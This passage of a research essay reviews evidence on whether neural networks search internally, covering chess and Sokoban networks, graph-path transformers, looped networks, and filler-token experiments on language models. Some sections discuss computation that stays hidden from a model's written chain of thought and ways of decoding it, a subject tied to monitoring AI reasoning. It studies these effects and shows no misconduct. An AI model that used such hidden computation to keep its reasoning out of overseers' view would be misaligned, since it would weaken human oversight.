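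A selective tree could go much deeper. If the network searched only three moves in each position, a nine-ply tree would have 19,683 leaves. It could also save space by searching every reply by the opponent but only one move of its own at each turn. Four plies would then have 1 × 30 × 1 × 30 = 900 leaves, and six would have 27,000. If White wins at every leaf, this smaller tree is enough to prove the win. The network would need a way to choose which of its own moves to try, and a policy network learns this from search.

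One number per leaf is a rough measure. If the network needed 64 numbers to describe each leaf, one per square, it would have room for only 768 leaves, fewer than the 900 in a full two-ply tree. But it could also need much less than one number per leaf, because many lines share the same facts. For example, a single feature for a rook's access to h4 could serve every line in which the rook goes there.

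The number of layers may be a tighter limit than the amount of memory. AlphaZero's search with 800 simulations adds at most about 800 positions to its tree, which is small compared with a memory of 49,152 numbers. But each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones and needs its own run of the network, so a 15-layer network cannot repeat this procedure in one pass and would have to examine many lines in parallel instead.

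If it took one layer to extend those lines by a ply and another to carry the results back by a ply, fifteen layers would allow about seven plies. Cruz's evidence for look-ahead in a Leela network also becomes very weak at the seventh ply. The match may be a coincidence, because nobody has shown that the network uses its layers in this way, and Ruoss and colleagues' chess networks gained no clear benefit from more than eight layers.

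### What the theorems leave open

The TC⁰ bound is about inputs that grow without limit, but a chessboard always has 64 squares. Each square is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most 13⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10⁷¹, arrangements. In principle, a circuit with one level of AND gates and one of OR gates could recognise every arrangement and give the best move. Fixed depth alone therefore does not rule out perfect play on an ordinary board, although nobody could build a circuit that large.

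To find a real limit for Leela's network, we would have to know what is possible with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and we can't learn that from the theorems. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their bound leaves open whether practical transformers can solve hard problems when the input is small.

The bound also applies only to exact solutions. A network that evaluates most trees correctly, or searches every tree to three plies and guesses beyond that, does not violate it. An upper limit on search is not evidence that a network does no search.

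We should be equally cautious about results on larger boards. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess on an *n* × *n* board takes time that grows exponentially with *n*. A fixed-depth transformer therefore cannot play perfectly on boards of every size, whether or not TC⁰ equals NC¹. The same is true of any program whose running time grows only polynomially, including a tree search with limited compute, so we cannot use the theorem to determine which of these programs search.

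Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and Merrill and Sabharwal list AI planning among the problems that, under standard assumptions, fixed-depth transformers cannot solve in general. This limit also concerns levels of unlimited size, so a network could still search well on the 10 × 10 levels it trained on.

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but, as Sanford and colleagues point out, this does not mean that a network can learn them.

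## Do trained networks learn to search within that limit?

A task with a known algorithm makes it easier to test whether training produces a search procedure. The studies of Leela's network did not control which tactics were in its training data, and nobody can say exactly what a correct chess procedure inside it would look like. In a small graph problem, experimenters choose every training example and set how far ahead the network has to look. They also know which intermediate results the algorithm should produce, so they can look for them in the activations.

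### Finding a route in one pass

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, gave small transformers a list of one-way links between points, with a start and a goal. The network had to name the next point on a route to the goal in a single pass. They measured the difficulty of each graph by its look-ahead,

*L* = min(|*P*|, max<sub>i</sub> |*S*<sub>i</sub>|),

where |*P*| is the length of the route to the goal and the |*S*<sub>i</sub>| are the lengths of paths that leave the start in other directions. If the goal is ten steps away but the longest wrong path ends after three, *L* is 3, because a search can rule out the wrong paths by following them to their ends.

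The choice of training graphs made a large difference. A six-layer network trained on random graphs of up to 41 points did poorly when it had to look five steps ahead. Few of its training examples required this, because most random graphs need only one or two steps of look-ahead. So Saparov and colleagues built a balanced set, in which every amount of look-ahead was equally common and simple shortcuts did not help. After training on 883 million of these examples, a network of the same size was nearly perfect on new graphs, including those that needed 20 steps, the most that would fit in its input.

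To identify the algorithm the network had learned, the researchers changed its attention weights one at a time and noted which changes affected its answer. They then altered the input to find out what information each important weight depended on. In almost all the examples they analysed, the network joined paths end to end. The activations for each point recorded which other points it could reach, and each layer merged these records. The researchers did not find this procedure when they ran the same analysis on an untrained network.

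This is good evidence of internal search. The network follows many paths at once, identifies which lead to the goal, and chooses its next step accordingly.

However, it does not take full advantage of doubling, because it often merges shorter paths than the longest available. Five perfect doublings would cover 32 steps, so a six-layer network can solve every training graph without doubling perfectly at each layer. This may be why a network trained on up to 12 steps of look-ahead could handle 13 and 14 steps, but no more.

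### Why larger graphs are harder to learn

Saparov and colleagues next trained eight-layer networks on larger and larger graphs, with 14 random initializations for each graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero. Making the networks bigger did not solve this. On graphs of up to 31 points, bigger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but their size had no clear relationship to how much training they needed to get past it.

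A route through 31 points has at most 30 steps, which five doublings would cover. So the difficulty is probably in finding the right weights, not a shortage of layers. Letting the networks write out a depth-first search made the task easier, but larger graphs were still difficult for them. All these networks were small, and Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger networks, gradually harder training examples, or repeated layers would help.

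Later work suggests that some training examples can steer a network away from the algorithm. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied graphs with two-way links, in which a network must identify which pairs of points are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can do this perfectly when connected points are at most 3<sup>*L*</sup> steps apart, and that, with nonnegative weights, it cannot do so for every graph in which connected points are farther apart. The reach triples with each layer because a point can attend to another point two steps away, with which it shares a neighbour, and copy that point's neighbours, which may be three steps away.

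A two-layer network should therefore be able to handle nine steps. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points. The transformers were almost perfect on new random graphs, but they almost always failed on graphs made of two separate ten-point chains, where the longest route has exactly nine steps. This failure is consistent with the transformers using a shortcut, predicting that two points are connected whenever both have many links.

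Ye and colleagues proved that training favours this shortcut in the simplified transformer when too many connected pairs lie beyond the network's reach. The network cannot trace those connections, but it can still reduce its error by guessing from the number of links. When they removed the graphs beyond that reach, both simplified and ordinary transformers learned the algorithm.

This result gives a practical way to avoid one kind of failure, but it probably does not fully explain what Saparov and colleagues found. They designed their balanced graphs to make shortcuts useless, and their networks seem to have had enough layers for those graphs.

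### Climbing a tree, one layer at a time

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) reports a slower procedure in a network that finds paths through trees. Each tree has 16 points and branches downwards from a root. The network receives a shuffled list of the tree's links and a goal at the end of one branch, then writes the path from the root to the goal. With six layers and 1.2 million weights, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

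The network works backwards from the goal:

1. The first layer copies the upper point of each link onto the token for its lower point. It also copies the goal to the position where the network will write its next answer.
2. The attention head in the second layer finds the link that leads down to the goal and copies its upper point to the same position.
3. Each later layer repeats this from the point just found, climbing one level.

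A network with *L* layers can climb *L* − 1 levels in this way, so this one can climb five. To test the explanation, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same point at the relevant level above the goal. If the head only supplies that point, the replacement should not hurt performance. The network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five steps.

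Climbing a tree to its root involves look-ahead but not search, because each point has only one link leading up and the network never has to choose between routes. The graphs that Saparov and colleagues used do not have this property.

When the goal is more than five steps away, the network also climbs from other points in the tree. It stores these partial paths at tokens whose own information it no longer needs. If one token holds the path A–E–B and the answer position holds B–C–G, the last layers can join them. Brinkmann and colleagues disrupted the stored paths by patching in activations from other trees. This had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away and very little at five, but it hurt performance considerably on longer paths.

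The last two layers also favour points directly below the current one that have further branches, since a point with nothing below it is a dead end unless it is the goal. This rule of thumb often gives the right answer because long paths in these trees tend to have few side branches. The network can also return to exact climbing later, because every point it writes brings it closer to the goal.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same task in a transformer with only one layer. The network first writes the path from the goal up to the root, then reverses it, so written steps take the place of layers.

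### Repeating the layers

A looped network applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so experimenters can run it for more iterations than it had in training. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) shows one working on a maze. After four iterations, the network's output contained two routes from one end of the maze. By the seventh, only the correct route remained. Two iterations later, a few pixels had changed and the answer was wrong again.

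*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) calls this deterioration overthinking. Earlier networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes could solve 13 × 13 ones, but their answers became wrong if they ran for too long. Bansal and colleagues gave their network the original maze again at every iteration, which they call recall. During training, they also let it run for a random number of iterations, then trained it to improve on the state it had reached. This discourages it from learning steps that work only at a particular iteration.

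After training on 9 × 9 mazes with at most 30 iterations, the new networks solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes. Without the change to training, they solved 83%, and without recall they failed. Given more iterations, they solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 × 201, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel. Bansal and colleagues also report that one network solved an 801 × 801 maze in 20,000 iterations, equivalent to about 100,000 layers.

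On mazes, the return curve rises until the network has found the route, then stays flat. The network keeps checking its route against the maze during the flat part, but further iterations cannot improve a correct route. When Bansal and colleagues erased the network's activations after 50 iterations, it solved the maze again from the input. When they moved the end of the maze by two steps, it corrected its route within a few iterations.

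They ran the same comparison on chess puzzles, training on the 600,000 easiest and testing on the next 100,000. Networks without both changes became much less accurate after about 70 iterations, while those with both kept their accuracy.

### A simple rule and a flat curve

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) found that Bansal and colleagues' network, which solves huge mazes, behaves much more like a simple rule called dead-end filling than like a search through possible routes. The rule blocks off dead ends, square by square, until only the route is left. Across 143,000 mazes, the network's output matched the rule's 98.8% of the time, including when the rule was wrong.

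The rule goes wrong in mazes with loops, because a loop has no dead end to fill and so stays in the answer. The network's accuracy fell sharply on these mazes, and running it for more than 30 iterations made no difference. Its return curve was flat because it had finished applying a rule that could not solve the problem.

The networks' behaviour does not perfectly match dead-end filling. In the training mazes, the start was always a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to have several neighbours, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would still solve those mazes. Training on some mazes with loops raised overall accuracy but made the networks worse at generalising to larger mazes.

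Dead-end filling also needs more iterations in larger mazes, but it never compares complete routes. So a network can benefit from thousands of extra iterations without searching.

A curve can also be flat while the activations keep changing. In most of the larger mazes, the network's state ended up alternating between two points, both of which produced the correct route, so a program that waited for the state to settle would never have stopped.

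### How extra loops create errors

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, worked out mathematically why performance can rise and then fall. Their simplified transformer repeats one attention layer to decide which points in a graph are connected. After *t* loops, its state is

*H*<sub>t</sub> = *E* + γ<sup>(3<sup>t</sup> − 1)/2</sup> (*P*<sup>3<sup>t</sup></sup> − *E*).

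The matrix *P* describes each point and its neighbours, and raising it to a higher power spreads this information further along the links. *E* has the same value for every pair of points, so it contains no information about the graph. The value of γ, which is learned during training, controls how much of the graph information remains.

If γ were exactly 1, every loop would spread the information three times as far. But a network trained with few loops cannot finish spreading it in all the training graphs. Mixing in a little of *E* reduces the average error, so training produces a γ slightly below 1. Each further loop then increases the share of *E*. If 99% of the graph information survives after the three loops used in training, about 75% survives after six loops, 43% after seven and 8% after eight. Eventually *E* dominates, and the network predicts connections between separate parts of the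 graph.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues trained the network on chains of four points, using three loops. It correctly identified all the connections in two chains of 16 points when it ran for six loops, but made mistakes with fewer or more. Training with more loops brought γ closer to 1 and widened the useful range of loop counts. If all the points in a test graph are connected, there is no upper limit on the number of loops, because the network cannot report a false connection.

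This account is exact only for the simplified network, but it shows that overthinking can come from a small bias that is harmless at the training depth.

### When does a looped network keep improving?

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, trained looped networks to settle into stable states that correspond to correct solutions. They started each training run from a random state and added a little noise at every step, so that the network would learn to reach the solution from many directions. Training used at most 16 iterations, but the network continued to improve far beyond that on a set of Sudoku puzzles:

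| Maximum iterations | Solved using all iterations | Solved with learned stopping | Average iterations with learned stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 84.3% | 84.0% | 5.4 |
| 64 | 90.9% | 90.1% | 10.9 |
| 256 | 94.6% | 93.7% | 23.8 |
| 1,024 | 96.1% | 95.3% | 58.7 |

The last two columns come from a version that learned when to stop. Even with 1,024 iterations available, it used fewer than 60 on average, so it must have stopped early on most puzzles. The average curve flattens because further iterations can help with only a few hard puzzles.

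More iterations help if the network is moving towards a correct stable state. They do not help if it has settled on a wrong one, though restarting from another random state might. On another test, Sudoku-Extreme, 64 iterations solved 93.0% of puzzles. Running the network from 128 random states and choosing the run that had settled most firmly raised this to 99.8%. Choosing between runs is an external search. Neither more iterations nor more restarts will help if the network has no stable state that gives the correct answer.

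Training can also remove the need for iterations. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes language models in which a main network proposes an initial state and a looped block refines it. As training continued, the main network's proposals moved closer to the final state, until the loop added little at run time. Even with no iterations, these models did better than larger standard transformers. Parcae, a looped model used for comparison, still depended on iterations after training, and improved with each one until it levelled off at about eight.

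### Fixed and repeated layers compared

Huang and colleagues also compared two networks of the same depth, one with 42 different blocks and one that repeated two blocks 21 times. Both solved about 94% of their training puzzles. On new Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, the network with 42 different blocks solved 2.6%, while the looped one solved 32.6% with about a twentieth as many weights. Repeating layers can therefore help a network learn a more general procedure, even without extra iterations.

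The search procedures used by fixed-depth and looped networks can be very similar. Ye and colleagues' simplified transformer and the looped one that Yang and colleagues studied both extend paths through a graph, and can triple their reach with each layer or loop. With three layers, the fixed network can find connections of at most 27 steps, but the looped network can run a fourth time and reach up to 81 steps.

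Saparov and colleagues' path-merging network has no equivalent setting. An experimenter could feed its final activations back into the first layer, but that layer was trained on lists of links, not on the records of reachable points that the last layer produces.

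## Do language models gain from extra tokens that carry no information?

A standard language model runs each of its layers once per token, so an experimenter can't give it more loops but can give it more tokens to process before it answers. In a typical experiment, the model has to answer without writing out any reasoning, but a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100 comes between the question and the answer. This filler is the same for every question, so it carries no information about any of them.

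Other experiments repeat the question. This adds no new facts either, but it lets the model process the second copy with access to the whole question.

### Wider, not deeper

A transformer processes filler tokens in parallel. Whenever information passes from one token to a later one, it also moves up a layer. In a model with 60 layers, the longest chain of computation between question and answer is therefore 60 layers, however many filler tokens separate them. Written reasoning gets around this limit because each token the model writes becomes input to its next pass through the layers.

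Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated how little depth the extra tokens add. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, they found that the number of simple operations that must happen one after another is at most

11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*,

where *T* is the number of tokens. Going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 raises this limit by 20 operations, or less than 0.2%. The increase comes from attention, which has to add up contributions from more tokens.

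The extra width can still be useful. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that filler lets a transformer of fixed depth compute more functions. In the paper's construction, each filler token stands for one gate or wire of a circuit, so more filler allows a larger circuit of the same depth. London and Kanade also trained two-layer transformers on parity, the problem of telling whether an odd or even number of switches are on. The transformers learned it with filler but apparently could not without it. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) also distinguishes the width of the computation, which filler controls, from its depth, which looping controls.

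A model that searches internally could therefore use filler to examine more lines side by side, but not to follow one line much further.

### Dots and repeated questions

As London and Kanade recount, Goyal and colleagues reported in 2024 that pretraining a model with up to 50 pause tokens before its answers improved its results on language and mathematics benchmarks. Pfau and colleagues showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that transformers could learn to use filler tokens on certain tasks, but noted that the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it.

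In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) compared filler with repetition on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They ran the tests in February and March 2025 and asked the models not to reason. Seven benchmarks, three of them in two formats, gave 70 combinations of model and test. Repeating the whole prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 combinations and never significantly reduced it. At the 10% significance level they used, chance alone would produce about seven significant results, split between gains and losses. Padding the prompt with periods to the length of the repeated prompt did not help.

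The difference probably arises because each token can use only what comes before it. If a list precedes the question, the model first processes the list without the question. When the prompt is repeated, the second copy of the list comes after the question, so the model can use the question while processing it. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to give the 25th name in a list of 50, repeating the prompt raised its accuracy from 21% to 97%. In multiple-choice tests, repetition helped more when the options came before the question. The periods lengthened the prompt just as much, so extra computation alone does not explain these gains.

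Repeating only part of the prompt may not help. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that repeating the question made no difference on three question-answering datasets. When Leviathan and colleagues let the models reason step by step, repeating the prompt had no significant effect in 22 of 28 tests. They point out that written reasoning often starts by restating the question anyway.

### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

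Some newer models do gain from filler. In July 2026, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, reported tests of 13 models on two kinds of calculation. One was multiplying two four-digit numbers, and the other was working out an expression with five to seven nested operations. Each prompt began with ten worked examples, and the filler was a count from 1 to 100. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models:

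| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | Nested arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
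| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

With 1,000 problems per test, each figure has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, so the changes for GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B could easily be due to chance. The same filler raised DeepSeek V3.2's multiplication score by 7.3 points but did not improve its nested arithmetic score.

The largest reported gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic, is also the least reliable. Baherwani and colleagues stopped other models from reasoning in writing by filling in the start of their answers, but Opus 4.6's API did not allow this. Opus 4.6 wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its outputs. The researchers discarded those outputs, and the problems that remained were probably easier than average.

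They looked more closely at Qwen3-235B, using 17 kinds of filler, including Fibonacci numbers, US states and random tokens. All 17 improved its accuracy on a third task, counting the variables in a piece of code, but none improved it on nested arithmetic. In multiplication, the effect depended on both the filler and the prompt. With 100 filler tokens and no worked examples, 12 kinds helped and five hurt. The kinds that hurt most tended to help most once the prompt included examples.

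These effects on multiplication are mostly small. With ten examples and 100 filler tokens, the average gain was 0.8 points. The digits of pi were among the fillers that helped with ten examples, but in a later run on the same task the model scored 69.8% with them and 70.3% without. The ranking of fillers may therefore be partly noise.

Filler can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to computation. When the team ran a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, on their own hardware, it multiplied correctly in 90.6% of cases. With animal names as filler, its accuracy fell to zero because it stopped using the short answer format and produced very long outputs.

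### Reading intermediate results from the filler

Also in July 2026, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, reported larger gains in two models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Each prompt contained five worked examples with filler in them. The tasks required one or more intermediate results, as these questions show:

- Adding to one fact: what is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?
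- Adding two facts: what is the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon?
- Finding a letter: what is the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana?
- Solving equations: a short chain in which each variable depends on the one before.

The figures for filler in the next table are close to the best that Brauer and colleagues found across several kinds and lengths of filler, so they make it look somewhat more useful than it is.

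| Task | Model | Correct without filler | Correct with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Letter | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% |

Accuracy rose with the amount of filler, then levelled off, and fell when the filler was very long. On the one-fact task, dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled versions of the sequences scored about 10 points lower. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

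The team used the logit lens to see what the models computed during the filler. This method takes activations from the middle of a network, passes them through its final output step, and lists the tokens that score highest. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first fact appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

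Further experiments showed that the model uses this information. A transformer stores keys and values for each token, which later tokens read through attention. Brauer and colleagues took 500 pairs of one-fact questions, where the two questions in each pair add the same number to different facts, and copied the stored values for 100 dots from one question into the other. Before the copying, the answer to the question they copied from ranked about 96th among the model's possible outputs. Afterwards it ranked about 11th, and the model gave it as its answer in 13% of cases.

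With two facts, the position also mattered. Copying only the 12 filler positions where the first fact was easiest to read produced 93% of the effect of copying the whole filler, while copying the other 41 had little effect.

The equation task gives a direct comparison with written reasoning. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 worked through the chain at the answer position, with earlier results in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. Filler spread these results over more positions, but their order across layers stayed the same. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. This is consistent with filler adding width and written steps adding depth, although Brauer and colleagues compared only visual averages on a single task.

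They also tested whether someone could recover the intermediate results without already knowing them. An automatic procedure ranked the tokens that the filler activations favoured and passed the top 50 to another language model. On questions the first model had answered correctly, this recovered the intermediate results in 82% to 94% of cases. The procedure may not work as well for results that can't be expressed as a single token.

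### One model, flat and rising

Leviathan and colleagues found that filler periods did not help DeepSeek V3, while Brauer and colleagues found that filler dots raised its accuracy on one task from 54% to 72%. The teams may have used different releases of the model, but their experiments also differed in ways that could explain the conflicting results. Leviathan and colleagues used general benchmarks and told the model to ignore the periods. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with clear intermediate results and showed the model examples in which filler came before a correct answer.

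The position of the filler matters too. For Claude Opus 4.5, a row of "pause" tokens after a multiplication question added 8.9 points, but the same row before the question, where the model cannot use it to process the question, added only 1.6.

A model's starting accuracy limits how much filler can help. Gemini 3 Flash already scored 96% on multiplication without filler, so it had little room to improve. Qwen3-235B solved only 11% of the nested arithmetic problems, which may have been too deep for it to solve in a single pass, regardless of width.

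The benefit also depends on training. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to try to teach Qwen3-235B to use filler, but neither produced a lasting benefit at test time. Pretraining seems to work better. *Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (2026) reports that a model pretrained with a pause on 100 billion tokens matched an ordinary one trained on 150 billion.

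But gains from such training do not have to come from extra computation at run time. In an experiment in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026), using pause tokens during fine-tuning reduced the overwriting of the model's earlier learning by a factor of about four. According to the paper, such effects occur even if the tokens are absent when the model runs.

Training can also give meaning to tokens that had none. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to reason in a reserved vocabulary of invented tokens. The models matched written reasoning with up to 11.6 times fewer tokens. They choose each token and take it back as input, so the tokens carry information and add depth to the computation.

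### Is the gain a return to computation?

Even when filler helps, the model may not be using it to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues found that counting, used as filler in a multiplication prompt without examples, raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. The gain remained when they blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them. With that block in place, the tokens could not have computed anything about the particular numbers being multiplied. They may have helped by changing how the model divided its attention.

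*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) attributes the gains to a shift in the model's activations. Baherwani and colleagues note that adjusting the activations directly reproduced the gains in that paper. However, the transplants in DeepSeek V3 show that filler positions carry results specific to a question, so the explanation may differ between models and tasks.

Filler is also a poor substitute for written reasoning. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) replaced all the numbers in written solutions with placeholders and asked models to complete the answers. Wordier versions of the same solutions helped, but filler of the same length gave none of that benefit.

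### Recall and arithmetic without search

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 always answered correctly when the prompt repeated the problem five times or included ten worked examples. A model has to recall 92 and 76 and add them, but it doesn't need to generate alternatives or choose between them. The tasks on which Brauer and colleagues decoded the intermediate results don't require this either, so a model can gain from extra compute without searching.

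Baherwani and colleagues speculate that filler supports an internal search by giving the model room to explore several candidate answers within one pass. After reinforcement learning with filler, Qwen3-235B was more likely to solve a problem at least once in eight attempts, but its accuracy on single attempts barely improved. More varied guessing would produce the same result, and they have no direct evidence that the model represents several candidates at once. They suggest saving the activations from the filler and sampling many answers from them to see whether the different candidates are already there.

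## Can a flat return show that no search is taking place?

A flat return can't rule out search, because a network can search without gaining from extra compute. Saparov and colleagues' route-finding network, for example, searches in a single pass, but running it again on the same graph brings no improvement. A gain doesn't establish search either, because a language model can gain from filler tokens without searching.

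This one case shows that a flat return cannot prove that a network does no search. A flat return could still be evidence against search, just as a negative medical test is evidence against a disease that the test sometimes misses. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a network that does search would also give a flat return.

### The argument from flat returns

At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

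1. A system that searches plays better when it has more compute.
2. This network does not play better when it has more compute.
3. Therefore, this network does not search.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and experience with game programs supports the claim that search improves with compute. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) says that faster hardware let chess programs build deeper search trees, a key reason for the success of IBM's Deep Blue. Guez and colleagues expect any good planner to perform better with more thinking time.

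Psychologists have used similar reasoning about people. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon reported that a top grandmaster's rating was only slightly lower when he played about six grandmasters at once than in tournament games. He had much less time per move to look ahead in the simultaneous games, so they concluded that recognition matters more than look-ahead in expert chess. This does not imply that grandmasters never look ahead.

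Their reasoning also depends on which processes suffer when a player is short of time. *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) states the common assumption that time pressure selectively hinders slow processes such as search. For a neural network, the corresponding assumption is that raising the compute setting makes more computation available to the search. That assumption is doubtful or plainly false in many of the experiments on neural networks.

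### Why more compute may not help a search

Even an ordinary tree search does not always benefit from more compute. In the 1980s, several researchers studied artificial games in which searching deeper did not help. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nau and colleagues later found that the problem is worst when there are many legal moves, when the values of neighbouring positions are only weakly related, and when the program's evaluation can take only a few values.

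A made-up example shows how a deeper search can go wrong. A program has to choose between a winning move and a losing one. It labels each position as won or lost, and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. If the program labels only the positions right after the two moves, and guesses when both get the same label, it picks the winning move 90% of the time.

When the program looks one ply deeper, it considers the opponent's 30 replies to each move. All 30 replies to the winning move leave the program with a won position, but one of the replies to the losing move refutes it. The program accepts a move only if it labels all 30 resulting positions as won. It accepts the winning move with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, and the losing move with probability 0.1 × 0.9²⁹, or about 0.5%. It therefore rejects both moves nearly every time and has to guess, so it picks the winning move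 only 52% of the time.

This is rare in real games, but Nau and colleagues found that it could happen in some sub-games of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

Even when a deeper search would find a better move, a network's score may not rise. The extra compute has to reach the search, and the search must have work left to do. The task must leave room for improvement, the network must be able to represent the better plan, and its output must follow that plan. The curve can go flat if any of these conditions fails:

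- The compute never reaches the search. The Sokoban ResNet, which appears to represent a plan, repeats the same computation at every step it waits.
- The search has converged. Looped Sudoku networks settle into a stable state, and further iterations leave them there.
- The task leaves no room to improve. MuZero already gets the highest possible score in Pong.
- The task exceeds what the search can represent. The DRC fails on zig-zag levels of 16 × 16 squares or more, however many thinking steps it has.
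- A later stage overrides the result. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's middle layers often favour the winning move in a puzzle but the final output favours another, sometimes even when the winning move is immediate checkmate.

Not all these networks are known to search, but each of these conditions would flatten the curve of one that did.

The premise that search improves with compute is therefore true only under certain conditions. We can repair the argument by adding these conditions to the premise, but an experimenter then has to show that they hold for the network and the task.

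### How much should a flat result change our minds?

Bayes' rule shows how much a flat result should change the odds that a network searches:

odds after the result = odds before × *P*(flat | search) / *P*(flat | no search).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares the probability of a flat result if the network searches with the probability if it does not.

Suppose we start with even odds that the network is searching. If the compute setting cannot affect the search, the return will be flat whether or not the network is searching. A flat return then has probability 1 in both cases, so observing one leaves the probability of search at 50%.

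If the setting can reach the search, a flat result might have a probability of 0.2 with search and 0.9 without. The second figure is below 1 because a network that does not search may also gain from extra compute. The probability of search then falls to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 18%.

These numbers are only illustrative, but we can ask what would justify the 0.2. Assume that a searching network gains whenever all five conditions hold, and that the conditions are independent. The experimenter would then have to be almost 96% confident in each one, because 0.956⁵ is about 0.8. With 80% confidence in each, the chance that they all hold is only 33%:

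| How sure the experimenter is | *P*(flat \| search) | *P*(flat \| no search) | Probability of search after a flat result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The setting cannot reach the search | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 80% sure of each condition | 0.67 | 0.9 | 43% |
| Almost 96% sure of each condition | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18% |

Moderate doubts about several conditions can therefore leave a flat result with little weight.

The conclusion also depends on earlier evidence. If experiments on a network's activations had already made search 90% likely, the odds before the test would be 9 to 1. Even the informative result in the last row would only reduce them to 2 to 1, or a 67% probability of search.

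### What makes a flat result informative?

The experimenter first needs evidence that the setting can reveal a gain from extra compute, preferably a gain in a similar network known to search. The closest published example is Guez and colleagues' comparison of DRCs with a standard LSTM. Only the DRCs gained from waiting, and all the networks attempted the same levels, so the levels and the size of the test cannot explain the LSTM's flat curve.

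That result is good evidence that the LSTM lacks the DRC's way of using extra steps, but weaker evidence that it doesn't search at all, since it might search briefly within one step without having learned to continue in the next. Researchers also disagree about whether the DRC searches. A network with a built-in planning procedure, such as a Value Iteration Network, would be a clearer control, because an experimenter could vary how many times it repeats its update.

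Knowing that the setting works across versions of a design also helps. Taufeeque and colleagues found that thinking steps also improved a small, single-layer DRC. The plan a probe could read from it improved too, although the probe was less accurate for distant pushes than in the larger network.

The system must also use the compute it is given. A language model with a limit of 10,000 tokens may stop after 2,000, in which case raising the limit to 20,000 would change nothing. An experimenter should therefore plot performance against the compute the system used, not against its limit. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* describes how Muennighoff and colleagues controlled the compute used by s1, a language model trained to reason in writing, by making it continue when it would have stopped.

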